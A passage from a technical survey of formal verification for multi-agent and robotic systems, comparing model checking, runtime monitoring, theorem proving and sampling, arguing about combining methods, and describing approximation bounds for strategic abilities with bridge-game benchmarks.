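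They also modelled an attack on five servers guarded by two defenders with a shared budget. The symbolic checker handled versions with more than a million states in under an hour. For a ten-step attack, it found that the defenders need a budget of between 10 and 14 units to keep a server from ending up compromised, depending on how they judge suspicious activity. The tool assumes full information, though real defenders see only what they monitor. To compensate, the model allows a defender to act against a server only when its recorded suspicion is high enough. This limits the available actions but does not force a defender to act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. The defenders could still monitor the right server by luck, so real defenders may need more than the computed minimum.

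### MCMAS measurements and Rakib's agents

In older measurements, running time depended heavily on the model. Lomuscio and colleagues checked a plain temporal property of 250 dining cryptographers, a model with 2,253 Boolean variables, in 3,040 seconds. A card game with 14 cards took 17,783 seconds despite having only 129 variables, and with 16 cards MCMAS did not finish within 24 hours. They also checked an ATL formula for a puzzle about 100 prisoners who must coordinate through a single light switch. The time rose from under half a second for 5 prisoners to nearly two hours for 25, the largest number in their results.

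Published timings for one protocol can also conflict. Lomuscio and colleagues report checking a knowledge property for 30 cryptographers in 1.5 seconds. In tests by He and Liu, MCMAS gave no result for 30 within 12 hours. It finished 32 in under two minutes, timed out again at 34, and finished 36 after 4.3 hours. Nearly all of those 4.3 hours went into building the model, and checking the formulas took only 28 seconds. He and Liu blame the way MCMAS searches for better variable orders while it runs.

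Their own tool fixes the order in advance from the structure of the model. It verified 36 cryptographers in about three seconds. When the cryptographers could act in parallel, it verified 1,200 in under 14 hours, on a model with an estimated 10^1080 states. The same tool ran out of memory at 20 cryptographers when it used an established alternative method for choosing the order. These checks concern what agents know, not what they can bring about, so the result for 1,200 cryptographers doesn't indicate how large a system could be verified against ATL properties.

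*Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Rakib, 2011) reports the opposite case, in which two symbolic checkers failed to verify a model with a modest number of states. The agents use only a few memory cells to try to derive a contradiction from a set of logical clauses. At each step, an agent reads a clause into memory or combines two clauses it already holds. NuSMV took 413 seconds for one agent with three propositional variables. With four variables, the model has 25.6 million reachable states, and neither NuSMV nor MOCHA could verify it. By the sixth round, the intermediate decision diagram had passed 35 million nodes. In comparison, NuSMV took 0.7 seconds on a standard model of a space shuttle's autopilot, which has about eight million times as many states.

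| Model | Tool | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle autopilot | NuSMV | 2.1 × 10^14 | 0.7 seconds |
| Memory cache protocol | NuSMV | 3.7 × 10^7 | 9 seconds |
| Reasoning agent, three variables | NuSMV | 874,097 | 413 seconds |
| Reasoning agent, four variables | NuSMV and MOCHA | 25,624,113 | not completed |
| Scheduler, six processes | MCMAS-SL[1G] | 257 | 60,851 seconds |

Rakib attributes the failure to the branching factor, the number of possible next steps from a state, which was at least 75 by that point. This is probably only part of the explanation, because He and Liu's tool handled parallel cryptographers better than sequential ones, even though the parallel ones also have a very large number of possible next steps. How tightly the variables depend on each other may matter more. The parallel cryptographers mostly act on their own variables, whereas a reasoning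 agent can hold any clause in any of its memory cells and combine it with the others. Rakib also tried an encoding that removes duplicate states. For two agents, it cut the number of states from 415,933 to 99,888, but the time rose from 252 to 1,250 seconds because the encoding needed extra variables.

Even a successful check covers only one system size. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) reports that MCMAS did not finish building a model of 90 robots within an hour, and notes that plain model checking can never prove that a property holds for every possible number of agents. The tools also take effort to use. In *Towards a Compositional and User-friendly tool for Multi-Agent Systems Verification*, Ferrando and Malvone criticise MCMAS for its hard-coded verification process and sparse documentation. They consider STV, another checker for strategic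 abilities, unsuitable for users without training in formal methods.

### Runtime verification

A monitor does not explore the state space, and its work per event depends on the formula rather than the number of states. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists an autonomous rover among the applications of monitors generated from formal descriptions.

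If a warehouse robot crashes only when two deliveries arrive in the same second, a runtime monitor used alone will not detect the fault in a year when that never happens. When it does happen, the monitor may raise the alarm only after the crash.

A monitor cannot decide some formulas, however long it runs. A single punishment makes G¬pun false and F pun true, but no finite observation can decide GF p, "p holds infinitely often", because any finite run could continue with p recurring forever or never holding again. If the system has a definite end, as an election does, the designer can evaluate the formula on the finished run, but the result applies only to that run.

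Claims about ability, such as ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G¬pun (voter v has a strategy that ensures she is never punished), are even harder to monitor. They depend on what would have happened under other choices, which the record of one run does not contain. If the coercer does not punish the voter, he may have chosen not to, even though she had no strategy to prevent it. If he does punish her, she may have had such a strategy and not used it.

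### Theorem proving

The hard part of theorem proving is finding the proof. The usual approach is to look for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every transition preserves, and that implies the desired property.

Suppose n robots share a narrow corridor, and two robots must never be in it together. They pass around one token, only the holder may enter, and the holder may pass the token on only while outside. The safety property is true but not inductive. Consider a state in which robot 1 is in the corridor without the token and robot 2 waits outside with it. The property holds in this state, but robot 2 may enter and violate it. The system can never reach this state, but the property alone does not exclude it. An inductive proof needs the stronger condition that there is exactly one token and any robot in the corridor holds it. Entering, leaving and passing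 the token all preserve this condition for any number of robots.

In this example the missing condition is obvious, but in a real protocol it may have dozens of clauses about messages in transit and half-finished actions. Finding them takes people who understand both the protocol and the proof tool. The effort can be worthwhile where failure would have serious consequences. Luckcuck and colleagues list surgical-robot control algorithms that researchers verified by proof. When a proof attempt fails, it is hard to tell whether the property is false or the invariant is too weak. A model checker that finds a violation can usually produce a run that violates the property.

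Language models can now write machine-checked proofs, which reduces this labour. The proof checker examines every step, so a person does not have to trust the model's reasoning. Explanations in ordinary prose lack that safeguard. *Towards LLM-based Generation of Human-Readable Proofs in Polynomial Formal Verification* (2025) includes an example in which a language model was asked to prove that decision diagrams for multiplication stay small. The model correctly replied that no such proof exists in general. It then suggested that a careful variable order sometimes makes the diagrams polynomial in practice, although Bryant's theorem rules out a polynomial bound under any order. Machine checking would have rejected a formal proof of the model's claim, but it would not reveal that a theorem describes the wrong system, such as one in which the token can never get lost.

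### Sampling

The margin of error in statistical checking depends on N, the number of independent runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The numerator is about 3.69 and the denominator is 0.0002, which gives about 18,400 runs. An error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the sample size is the same for ten agents or ten thousand, though each run takes longer to simulate with more agents. Luckcuck and colleagues list a study that used sampling to check collision avoidance among a large and changing number of vehicles.

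If only one run in a million fails, a sample of 18,400 runs has about a 1.8% chance of containing a failure. It would take about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At that rate, a fleet that makes ten million trips a year would have about ten failures a year. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots.

Sampling also requires a probability for every choice, including the choices of opponents. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker chooses correctly between two moves twenty times in a row. An attacker who picks at random succeeds about once in a million runs, but one who has worked out the sequence succeeds every time. The estimated probability can therefore be accurate for random behaviour without showing whether the attacker has a winning strategy.

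| Method | What it covers | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model checking | every run of one finite model | time and memory for each global state | other numbers of agents, and errors in the model |
| Symbolic model checking | every run of one finite model | depends on diagram sizes, which are hard to predict | other numbers of agents, and errors in the model |
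| Bounded model checking | every run up to a chosen length | grows with that length | violations that occur later |
| Runtime verification | the runs that actually occur | little per event, but needs access to the events | all other runs, goals such as GF p, and abilities |
| Theorem proving | every run, often for any number of agents | finding invariants and writing the proof | whether an unproved property is false, and errors in the model |
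| Sampling | random runs under assumed probabilities | some 18,400 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence | rare failures and deliberate opponents |

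## The argument for combining methods, and what a combination must prove

Every verification method leaves something open, and the gaps differ from method to method. This is the starting point of the argument for combined verification, which has four premises:

1. No single method covers all the parts and properties of a realistic agent system.
2. Different methods fail in different places.
3. Engineers can join results from different methods without changing what the results mean.
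4. Joining methods costs less than stretching one method over the whole system.

The argument is best known from robotics. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, argue that robots need "integrated formal methods", their term for such combinations. They mainly defend the claims about coverage and differing failures. They acknowledge that they knew of several bespoke projects for joining results, but no general framework. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, also see opportunities in robotics, as well as threats to adoption, and call for both empirical and theoretical research.

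### Coverage, failures and cost

The coverage premise is plausible for robots because a single robot may contain a planner, a motor controller and a neural network for vision. Farrell and colleagues cite a comparison of four specification languages for robot swarms that found none sufficient alone. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) needed one tool for the rover's decision-making program and another for the messages between its components. But both tools are model checkers, so the example shows the limits of a single tool rather than of model checking.

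A better reason to accept the premise is that engineers cannot determine some of the relevant facts from a model written before deployment. They can only find out by observation whether a floor is slippery today or whether another company's web service responds on time.

Most published verifications of robots still use only one method. In the 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, 8 of 63 core papers (13%) combined methods, while 32 used model checking, 3 used theorem proving and 3 used runtime monitoring. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found that 31 of 181 papers (17%) combined methods and 136 used only one.

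The gap of four percentage points is weak evidence that combinations are becoming more common. It could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, and the newer survey covers 2007 to 2024, which includes the whole period of the older one. Azaiez and colleagues also warn that they used different databases and search terms, and searched for the three main methods by name but not for combinations. The low share doesn't refute the coverage premise either, since a paper that verifies one part of a robot may need only one method.

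The claim that methods fail on different problems is mostly right. Proofs can cover systems too large for a model checker, and model checking can settle questions that monitors cannot. Della Monica and Francalanza (2019) note that model checking can give a yes or no answer for both safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

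However, a model checker and a theorem prover that work from the same model share its errors. If the model omits the voter who forges her receipt, both will miss her. A monitor is more useful against this kind of error because it checks the running system, but it will still enforce a badly written requirement.

The premise that combining methods reduces the work of verification has the least direct evidence. In principle, two components with a million states each can have 10^12 joint states, while checking them separately covers only two million. But each separate check needs an assumption about the other component, and the reduction disappears if that assumption is nearly as complicated as the component itself.

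*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an inspection rover that plans routes on a grid. The model checker could not verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4, but a proof in Event-B, a modelling language with proof tools, covered grids of any size. The proof required the engineers to replace the planner with a more abstract version, which may have been less accurate.

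### Five ways of combining

Combinations differ in what one method passes to the other, and therefore in what can go wrong between them.

| Way of combining | Example | What the join depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One method shrinks the problem for another | A proof shows that the coercer can treat nine of ten candidates alike. A model checker then checks an election with two candidates. | The smaller model must preserve the answer. |
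| Two methods bound the answer from both sides | If a coalition fails even with full information, the answer is no. If a search finds a uniform strategy that works, the answer is yes. | Each method must be right about the answer it is used for. |
| Different methods take different components | Engineers model check a rover's decision program. They test its vision component on images. | Each component must deliver what the next one assumes. |
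| One method works before deployment and another during operation | A model checker proves that a web shop meets its deadlines if a card company answers within 15 milliseconds. A monitor times the answers. | The monitor must observe everything the assumption mentions. |
| One method proposes and another certifies | A language model proposes the invariant "there is exactly one token, and any robot in the corridor holds it". A proof checker confirms that every transition preserves it. | The certified statement must be the one the designer needs. |

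Projects can mix these, and monitoring can also come first. Della Monica and Francalanza, in *Towards A Hybrid Approach to Software Verification*, split a requirement into two alternatives, either of which is enough. A single observed run can prove the first, that the system can do *a* and then *b*, but no single run can prove the second, that it can do *a* and reach a point where *c* is impossible. They suggest monitoring a pilot launch for "*a* and then *b*" and using the model checker only if that sequence never occurs. Both alternatives are formulas of the same logic, so the engineers don't need to translate between them.

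### Model checking under a monitored assumption

*Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck, 2014) gives a general way to divide verification between model checking and monitoring. Let β be the property that matters and α an assumption. Before deployment, a model checker proves α → β. During operation, a monitor checks α, and any run that satisfies α also satisfies β. If α fails, β may or may not hold, and the system needs a response, such as a warning or a direct monitor for β.

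The scheme requires α to be a safety property, so that a monitor can detect a violation after finitely many steps. It must also take fewer resources to monitor α than β, since otherwise the engineers could skip the model checking and monitor β directly. The web shop in the table is one example, with the 15-millisecond limit as α.

Their most detailed example is a lock that should admit only one process at a time to a critical section, such as the code that withdraws money from a joint account. A process that wants to enter writes its own number into a shared variable. It then waits until all other processes are idle or another process has overwritten the number.

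The lock works with two competitors. If process 1 writes its number and process 2 then overwrites it, process 1 enters and process 2 waits. A third competitor breaks the lock, because when process 3 writes its number, process 2 can enter while process 1 is still inside. Hinrichs and colleagues proved that, for any number of processes, no two are inside together (β) as long as at most two compete (α).

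In this small example, β is about as easy to monitor as α, since both only require counting. The scheme is more useful when monitoring β takes much more computation. Hinrichs and colleagues cite a tool that could slow a Java program tenfold or more while detecting race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which processes access shared data. A bank might accept that slowdown in the rare moments when three people withdraw money at once. If the monitor for β starts only then, it may also need a record of earlier events, which the system must already have kept.

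In *Combine Model Checking and Runtime Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2021) comment that Hinrichs and colleagues gave realistic examples but did not address the technical aspects. This criticism is slightly unfair to the lock proof, though the general scheme does leave the choice of α to the developer. Ferrando and Malvone also say that combining model checking with runtime verification is difficult mainly because the former examines a model and the latter examines a real running system.

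### What a sound combination owes

Suppose method 1 proves that component C satisfies β under assumption α, and method 2 is meant to establish α. To combine the two results, we must also show that α means the same thing in both formalisms and that it holds of the deployed system. Neither condition follows from the two results being correct.

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues give rules for the logical part of such a join. They wrote them for robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Each node has a contract, consisting of a condition "pre" on its input and a condition "post" on its output. For two nodes in sequence, the rule has four premises:

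- pre₁(in₁) → F post₁(out₁)
- pre₂(in₂) → F post₂(out₂)
- out₁ = in₂
- post₁(out₁) → pre₂(in₂)

The conclusion is pre₁(in₁) → F post₂(out₂), which means that if the first node receives acceptable input, the second will eventually produce the promised output. The fourth premise is the important one, because it requires the first node's guarantee to imply the second node's assumption. In a simulated nuclear store, for instance, a sensor node labels each radiation reading green, orange or red, and the rover's decision-making node assumes it receives one of those labels.

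Similar rules cover outputs that branch and inputs that merge. The merging rule assumes that an output stays valid once a node has produced it. This can fail if one node reports "path clear" and the other input arrives a minute later. The rules exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 56 published verifications and judged the approach applicable to 20. Another 20 involved swarms or distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar components, which the rules cannot handle.

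The rules show only that the contracts fit together. Someone still has to show that each node obeys its contract, using methods that range from model checking to ordinary tests. Luckcuck and colleagues leave the formal link between the contracts and these methods out of scope, so a contract can guide the verification of a node, but there is no guarantee that the property checked means the same as the contract.

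A monitor can help with the deployed system if it has access to the right facts. Names and data types in a contract may differ from those in the running software, and some information never appears in a message. In the nuclear store simulation, the engineers had to make the decision-making node publish its belief about which waypoint the rover had reached. A monitor that reads this message checks only what the node believes about the rover's position, and that belief could be wrong. *Give Me a Hand* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) notes that runtime verification normally assumes a monitor that can perceive everything, and that faulty sensors can undermine this assumption.

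Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* addresses the gap between model and system with monitors that check whether the running system still complies with the verified model. If it doesn't, a safe fallback action takes over.

### Two correct results that do not combine

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives up to a robot arm. When the arm starts to swing, it plans its path around the vehicle's current position, so the vehicle must stand still until the swing is over. Two teams verify the machines separately.

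The arm team uses a theorem prover and a model with positions and speeds. The team proves β, "the arm never touches the vehicle", under the assumption α, "whenever the arm moves, the vehicle is stopped". In this model, "stopped" means the vehicle's speed is zero.

The vehicle team uses model checking to verify the control program, which releases the arm and keeps the vehicle waiting until the swing is over. The team proves that the vehicle is stopped whenever the arm moves. The program has no variable for the vehicle's actual speed, so "stopped" means that the program has sent the stop command and has not sent a drive command since.

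The vehicle team's result is α word for word, so the two results seem to prove β. But suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared:

| Time since stop command | Speed | Distance travelled | "Stopped" in the control program | "Stopped" in the arm model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 m/s | 0 m | true | false |
| 1 s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m | true | false |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | 2 m | true | true |

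The program can release the arm as soon as it sends the command. The vehicle then rolls on for two metres, possibly into the arm. Each team's proof is correct, but the vehicle team has proved a different statement from the one the arm team needs.

Using two names, "sent" and "still", shows the gap. The join requires "sent → still", which is false for two seconds. The weaker "sent → F still" is true but doesn't help, because the arm may move before the vehicle comes to rest.

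One repair is to make the program wait two seconds before it releases the arm. That requires a third result, about braking, that holds for the real vehicle. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the vehicle is still moving at 1 metre per second after the wait and needs four metres in total to stop. The program could instead wait until a sensor reads zero speed, but then the proof depends on the sensor.

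This mistake is easy to make with real robot software. In the simulation by Cardoso and colleagues, a "stop action" follows every movement and sets the speed of all the wheels to zero. The software controls the wheels by publishing speed commands, so the zero is a command rather than a measurement of their speed.

### Objections

Critics can object that every join between formalisms needs a translation, and that translations introduce errors. The ROS contracts show how easily this can happen. When a message has more fields than a contract function has parameters, the mapping rule matches them by type, in order of appearance. A message that lists two integer coordinates as y, x instead of x, y would therefore match without warning. The paper also describes a monitor's "false" verdict inconsistently, as signaling a violation in the main text and no violation in a footnote.

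One remedy is to write each requirement only once. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes how engineers used FRET, a NASA requirements tool, to formalise 28 requirements for the inspection rover, and verified them with two different tools. This gives the tools a common source of requirements. However, the engineers also modelled the rover in three languages, and shared requirements don't guarantee that the models agree.

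Whether circular assumptions are harmful depends on the property being proved. Suppose each of two robots sends only valid messages as long as it has received only valid ones so far. Neither has received an invalid message at the start, so the first message is valid and, by induction, so is every later one. Now suppose each robot is guaranteed to move eventually if the other does. Both guarantees hold even if neither robot ever moves, so they can't prove that either will. Excluding all circular assumptions, as Luckcuck and colleagues do, is safe, but it also rules out sound arguments like the first.

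Combining tools can raise or lower the risk of error, depending on how they are arranged. Suppose two tools each have an independent 1% chance of giving a wrong verdict. If the system is split between them and the final claim needs both verdicts, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 2%. If both tools cross-check the same claim and engineers accept it only when the tools agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%. An unreliable proposer adds no risk of a false proof as long as the certifier checks everything it produces.

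The need for expertise is harder to answer. The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues found that developers already saw formal methods as a complicated extra step, and that models were often locked into one tool. Later, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues chose first-order logic for their contracts because many people understand it, and their software generates the monitors automatically. But people still have to simplify the system, write the contracts and apply the joining rules by hand. Employing a specialist for each tool doesn't solve the problem either. Each team in the example of the arm and the vehicle understood its own model, but someone must also understand both sides of the join.

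Finally, a sceptic could object that better abstraction or better algorithms within one method would work as well as combining methods. This objection is serious for problems of scale. He and Liu's model checker handled 36 dining cryptographers in about three seconds, while MCMAS needed more than four hours, and the main change was a better variable order. The rover planner doesn't settle the question, because the engineers changed both the method and the model, and the simpler planner might have helped the model checker too.

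The objection is less convincing where the missing information is outside the model. No abstraction of the control program can establish, for example, that the floor is dry. An abstraction must also be shown to preserve the answer, and using a theorem prover to show this already combines two methods.

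## Bounding the answer from both sides and shrinking the model

For a coalition with partial sight, a full-information check is reliable only when it returns "no". A checker that also had a cheap test with a reliable "yes" could settle many questions without searching through whole uniform strategies. Jamroga, Michał Knapik, Kurpiewski and Mikulski developed such a pair of tests for memoryless strategies. They translate a formula φ into two formulas that take less work to check:

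trL(φ) ⇒ φ ⇒ trU(φ)

The formula φ is true if its lower bound trL(φ) is true, and false if its upper bound trU(φ) is false. When the lower bound is false and the upper bound is true, the method returns "unknown". The upper bound applies the full-information check to every state that some member of the coalition considers possible. A correct lower bound was harder to find.

### Why the obvious lower bound is wrong

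The obvious candidate is backward labelling with uniform steps. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp it computes

μZ.(p ∨ ⟨A⟩Z)

Here μZ stands for the smallest set Z that fits the description. ⟨A⟩Z means that coalition A has a uniform choice of actions that leads into Z at the next step, from every state its members consider possible.

A two-state example shows that this procedure can give the wrong answer. Suppose a guard cannot see whether a door is locked and can only wait, which leaves the door as it is. Let p mean "the door is locked", and suppose p is true in the actual state. The procedure starts by labelling every state where p holds, including the actual one, so it returns "yes" for ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩Fp. The correct answer under the subjective reading is "no", because a strategy must also succeed from the other state the guard considers possible, where the door stays unlocked forever.

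The procedure can also miss strategies. Suppose an agent's plan leads to a state s from which it can reach the goal, but s looks the same to the agent as a state t from which it can't. Although the plan never enters t, the procedure looks for a choice that works in both states, finds none, and rejects s.

In *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015), Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski compared this translation's results with answers they worked out by hand for two benchmarks. In Castles, workers attack or defend three castles, and each worker sees only which castles have fallen and whether she may currently defend. In TianJi, a general and a king race their horses one pair at a time, and neither sees which horses the other has left. In a variant, the general sees the king's horse before choosing his own.

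Across 36 comparisons, the translation never returned a false "yes", but it found only 2 of the 18 abilities that existed. It gave 20 correct answers in total, compared with 18 for a program that always returned "no".

### The steadfast step

The first repair is to start from the states where every member of the coalition knows that p holds, written E_A p. This rules out the guard's false "yes", and Jamroga and colleagues proved that for a single agent it gives a correct lower bound. For two agents it can still fail. Their counterexample turns on a pattern like this one, where play can enter any of four states and a wrong joint action loses:

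| State | Joint actions that reach the goal | Agent 1 confuses it with | Agent 2 confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (a, x) | s2 | nothing |
| s2 | (a, x) or (b, y) | s1 | s3 |
| s3 | (a, x) or (b, y) | s4 | s2 |
| s4 | (b, y) | s3 | nothing |

The procedure examines each state in a group with the states that at least one agent confuses with it. For s1 and s2, it finds that (a, x) works in every state in the group, and for s3 and s4, it finds that (b, y) does. It therefore labels all four states, but no single uniform strategy wins in all of them. Agent 1 must play a in s1, and therefore also in s2. It must play b in s4, and therefore also in s3. Agent 2 would then have to play x in s2 and y in s3, which it cannot tell apart.

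The "steadfast" next-step operator, written ⟨A⟩•, solves this by including every state reachable through such chains of confusion. These states form the common-knowledge neighbourhood. Here it contains all four states, so the operator requires one strategy that works in all of them, and it correctly evaluates to false because no such strategy exists.

The operator also allows success to take more than one step. Suppose a robot in a dark corridor can't tell whether it is one or two steps from the exit. Walking on will get it out either way, but the ordinary operator rejects the plan because the robot might not get out in one step. ⟨A⟩•Z is true in a state if A has a uniform strategy such that every run from anywhere in the neighbourhood reaches Z after one or more steps and stays inside the neighbourhood until then.

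The lower bounds are:

| Formula | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp | μZ.(E_A p ∨ ⟨A⟩•Z) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gp | νZ.(C_A p ∧ ⟨A⟩•Z) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(r U p) | μZ.(E_A p ∨ (C_A r ∧ ⟨A⟩•Z)) |

νZ stands for the largest set that fits, and C_A p means that p holds throughout the neighbourhood. For negation the bounds swap: the lower bound of ¬φ is the negation of the upper bound of φ.

The definition needs the words "one or more steps". The version printed by Jamroga and colleagues, and again by Kurpiewski, also allows zero steps. Read literally, that version would make the bound for G hold in any state where p is common knowledge now, even if p fails a moment later. Their proof for G uses at least one step, so the slip is in the definition and is easy to correct.

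The bounds are sound because common-knowledge neighbourhoods never overlap. The program fixes a plan for a whole neighbourhood at a time and never changes it, so the plans together form one uniform strategy.

For formulas about single agents, computing both bounds takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. For larger coalitions, the complexity is between NP and Δ2P in the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the whole model. This reduces the computation needed when the members know similar things. Otherwise the neighbourhood can cover the entire state space, which Kurpiewski reports it often does in practice.

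Both bounds also hold for agents with perfect recall, so the method can settle some instances of that undecidable problem.

### When the lower bound is tight

Nobody has characterised exactly when the lower bound gives the right answer, but Jamroga and colleagues proved a necessary condition. If the lower bound is true, the coalition has a "recomputable" strategy, which would still win if its members forgot their plan halfway and considered every state compatible with what they saw. The lower bound misses an ability if every winning strategy depends on the agents remembering what they have already done. It also misses strategies that reach the goal without the coalition noticing.

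Castles and TianJi fail the condition because their states don't record enough of the coalition's earlier moves. One step before victory, the workers still have to allow for situations that their own plan could never have produced. Jamroga and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are unrealistic, since agents rarely forget what they did a few steps ago. This is reasonable, but the modeller then has to store those moves in the state, which makes the model larger.

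### Merging states

The bounds simplify the formula and leave the model as large as before. May/must abstraction simplifies the model instead. It merges similar states and actions, and treats the agents outside the coalition as unpredictable surroundings. Kurpiewski describes two merged models, one that can only understate what the coalition can do and one that can only overstate it:

| Question about merged states S and T | Lower model | Upper model |
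|---|---|---|
| When does p hold in S? | p holds in every member of S | p holds in at least one member |
| When may an agent use an action in S? | every member that might be the actual state allows it | at least one such member allows it |
| When does an agent confuse S with T? | some member of S looks like some member of T | every member of S looks like every member of T |
| When can a joint action lead from S to T? | it leads from some member of S into T | it leads from every member of S into T |

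A "yes" in the lower model and a "no" in the upper model both carry over to the original. In a formula with nested coalition operators, one part may have to hold in the lower model and another in the upper. Kurpiewski therefore marks each subformula with the model in which to evaluate it, and negation switches the mark to the other model.

The two kinds of approximation can be combined if both err in the same direction. If the lower-bound formula is true in the lower model, the original formula is true in the original model, because both approximations can only remove abilities. If the upper-bound formula is false in the upper model, the original formula is false in the original model. Evaluating a lower-bound formula in the upper model would establish nothing, since the model could overstate abilities and hide what the formula understates. The drawback of combining the methods is that each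 adds its own "unknown" answers.

### Leaving out redundant orders and inferior choices

Partial-order reduction shrinks a model without losing any answers, but only for asynchronous systems, in which agents act at their own pace. Suppose ten voters outside the coalition each take one private step that affects nothing in the formula. These steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 global states. All the orders have the same effect on the formula, so the program can keep just one order, which has 11 states.

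In general, the program explores only some of the possible events in each state, under three conditions:

- No event that depends on a chosen event can happen before one of the chosen events does.
- If the program leaves events out, the chosen ones must be invisible, meaning that they change no proposition in the formula and belong to no agent in the coalition.
- Every cycle contains a state where the program explores everything, so it can't postpone an event forever.

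The reduced model then satisfies the same formulas as the full one, provided the formulas contain no next-step operator and no nested coalition operators. The formulas may mention what agents know if the program treats those agents' events as visible. Under the subjective reading, the program must also start from every state that the coalition can't distinguish from the real start.

DominoDFS, an algorithm by Kurpiewski, Knapik and Jamroga, prunes the search for a strategy and leaves the model unchanged. It handles goals of the form Fp, building a uniform strategy step by step and backtracking when it gets stuck. Before branching, it discards actions that create loops or are dominated by another action. One partial strategy dominates another if both start from the same states and, from each of these, the first can exit only into states where the second could also exit.

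For example, if flying north always brings a drone to square 4, while flying east brings it to square 4 or 5 depending on the wind, north dominates east. Any plan that works from both squares also works from square 4, so the program can drop east. Kurpiewski cites a proof that replacing a partial strategy with a dominating one never turns a winning strategy into a losing one. But checking whether a partial strategy is the best possible is co-NP-complete, so the program compares only the actions available at its current step.

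In *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) instead start with a winning full-information strategy, the kind that makes an upper bound true, and repair it. Each repair removes conflicts, where the strategy prescribes different actions in states that look alike, or narrows the set of possible outcomes. If no conflicts remain, the repaired strategy proves that the answer is "yes". Otherwise, the program still returns a usable but imperfect strategy. They report that this method found uniform winning strategies in models with small observation classes, where both DominoDFS and the fixpoint bounds consistently failed.

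On an asynchronous model, partial-order reduction can precede any of the other methods, because the reduced model has the same answer. Abstraction can precede either the bounds or DominoDFS. A strategy that DominoDFS finds in the lower model proves "yes" for the original. Kurpiewski recommends trying the bounds first, then DominoDFS if the bounds are inconclusive.

### What the bridge experiments measured

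In bridge, four players each play one card to a trick. The declarer plays her own hand and her partner's, which lies open on the table, but she can't see the opponents' cards. The model has no trumps, and she wins if she takes more than half the tricks. Under the subjective reading, her strategy must work for every distribution of the hidden cards. She remembers which cards have been played, but not who played them.

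Kurpiewski checked ⟨⟨declarer⟩⟩F win on small decks in which each suit has as many cards as each hand. The times below are in seconds and include generating the model. MCMAS is the exact baseline, with a time limit of 48 hours.

| Cards per hand | States | MCMAS | Bounds, Python | Bounds, optimised C++ | DominoDFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 346 | 8,712 (one deal) | 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 0.01 |
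| 3 | 12,953 | timeout | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 617,897 | timeout | 384 | 5.5 | 160 |
| 5, one chosen deal | 2,443,467 | timeout | 8,951 | 39 | 1,373 |
| 5, random deals | 15,190,971 | timeout | out of memory | 138 | out of memory |
| 6, one chosen deal | 70,094,091 | timeout | out of memory | 4,524 | out of memory |

The bounds agreed on every deal for which the program finished, but this result applies to small decks. Jamroga and colleagues checked selected larger deals by hand and found that the gap between the bounds grows once the deck has more than 20 cards. The 24-card deal in the last row is a single chosen example.

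Most of the gain over MCMAS comes from computing bounds instead of answering the original question. The unoptimised Python program stored states one by one, yet it needed only a hundredth of a second where MCMAS needed almost two and a half hours. Better engineering then cut the time for the chosen five-card deal from 8,951 to 39 seconds. The new version stores transitions between observation classes instead of single states, merges sets of classes more efficiently, and discards earlier rounds of the game from memory. It is also written in C++, so the table doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the new data structures and how much from the change of language. Such timings also vary a great deal. The 2016 paper by Jamroga and colleagues reports 76 hours for the lower bound on a five-card model of the same size, also with a plain Python program, compared with under two and a half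 hours in the dissertation.

The steadfast operator contributed nothing to these results because everyone in ordinary bridge sees each card played, and the steadfast and ordinary operators coincide for a single agent who notices every move. To test the difference between the operators, the researchers made the declarer absent-minded. She doesn't see the cards in a trick until it ends, and she may play her own card at any moment.

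| Cards per hand, absent-minded declarer | Bounds agree, steadfast operator | Bounds agree, ordinary operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 35% |

With the ordinary operator, the lower bound never proved a "yes", so the bounds agreed only on deals where the upper bound returned "no". The two columns come from separate samples of random deals, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. MCMAS took 9.7 hours on a 19-state model of this game and did not finish on any larger model. The bounds program ran out of memory with four cards per hand.

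Kurpiewski copied the abstraction from a habit of human players, who ignore the exact rank of low cards and write a hand such as A K 9 2 as "A K x x".

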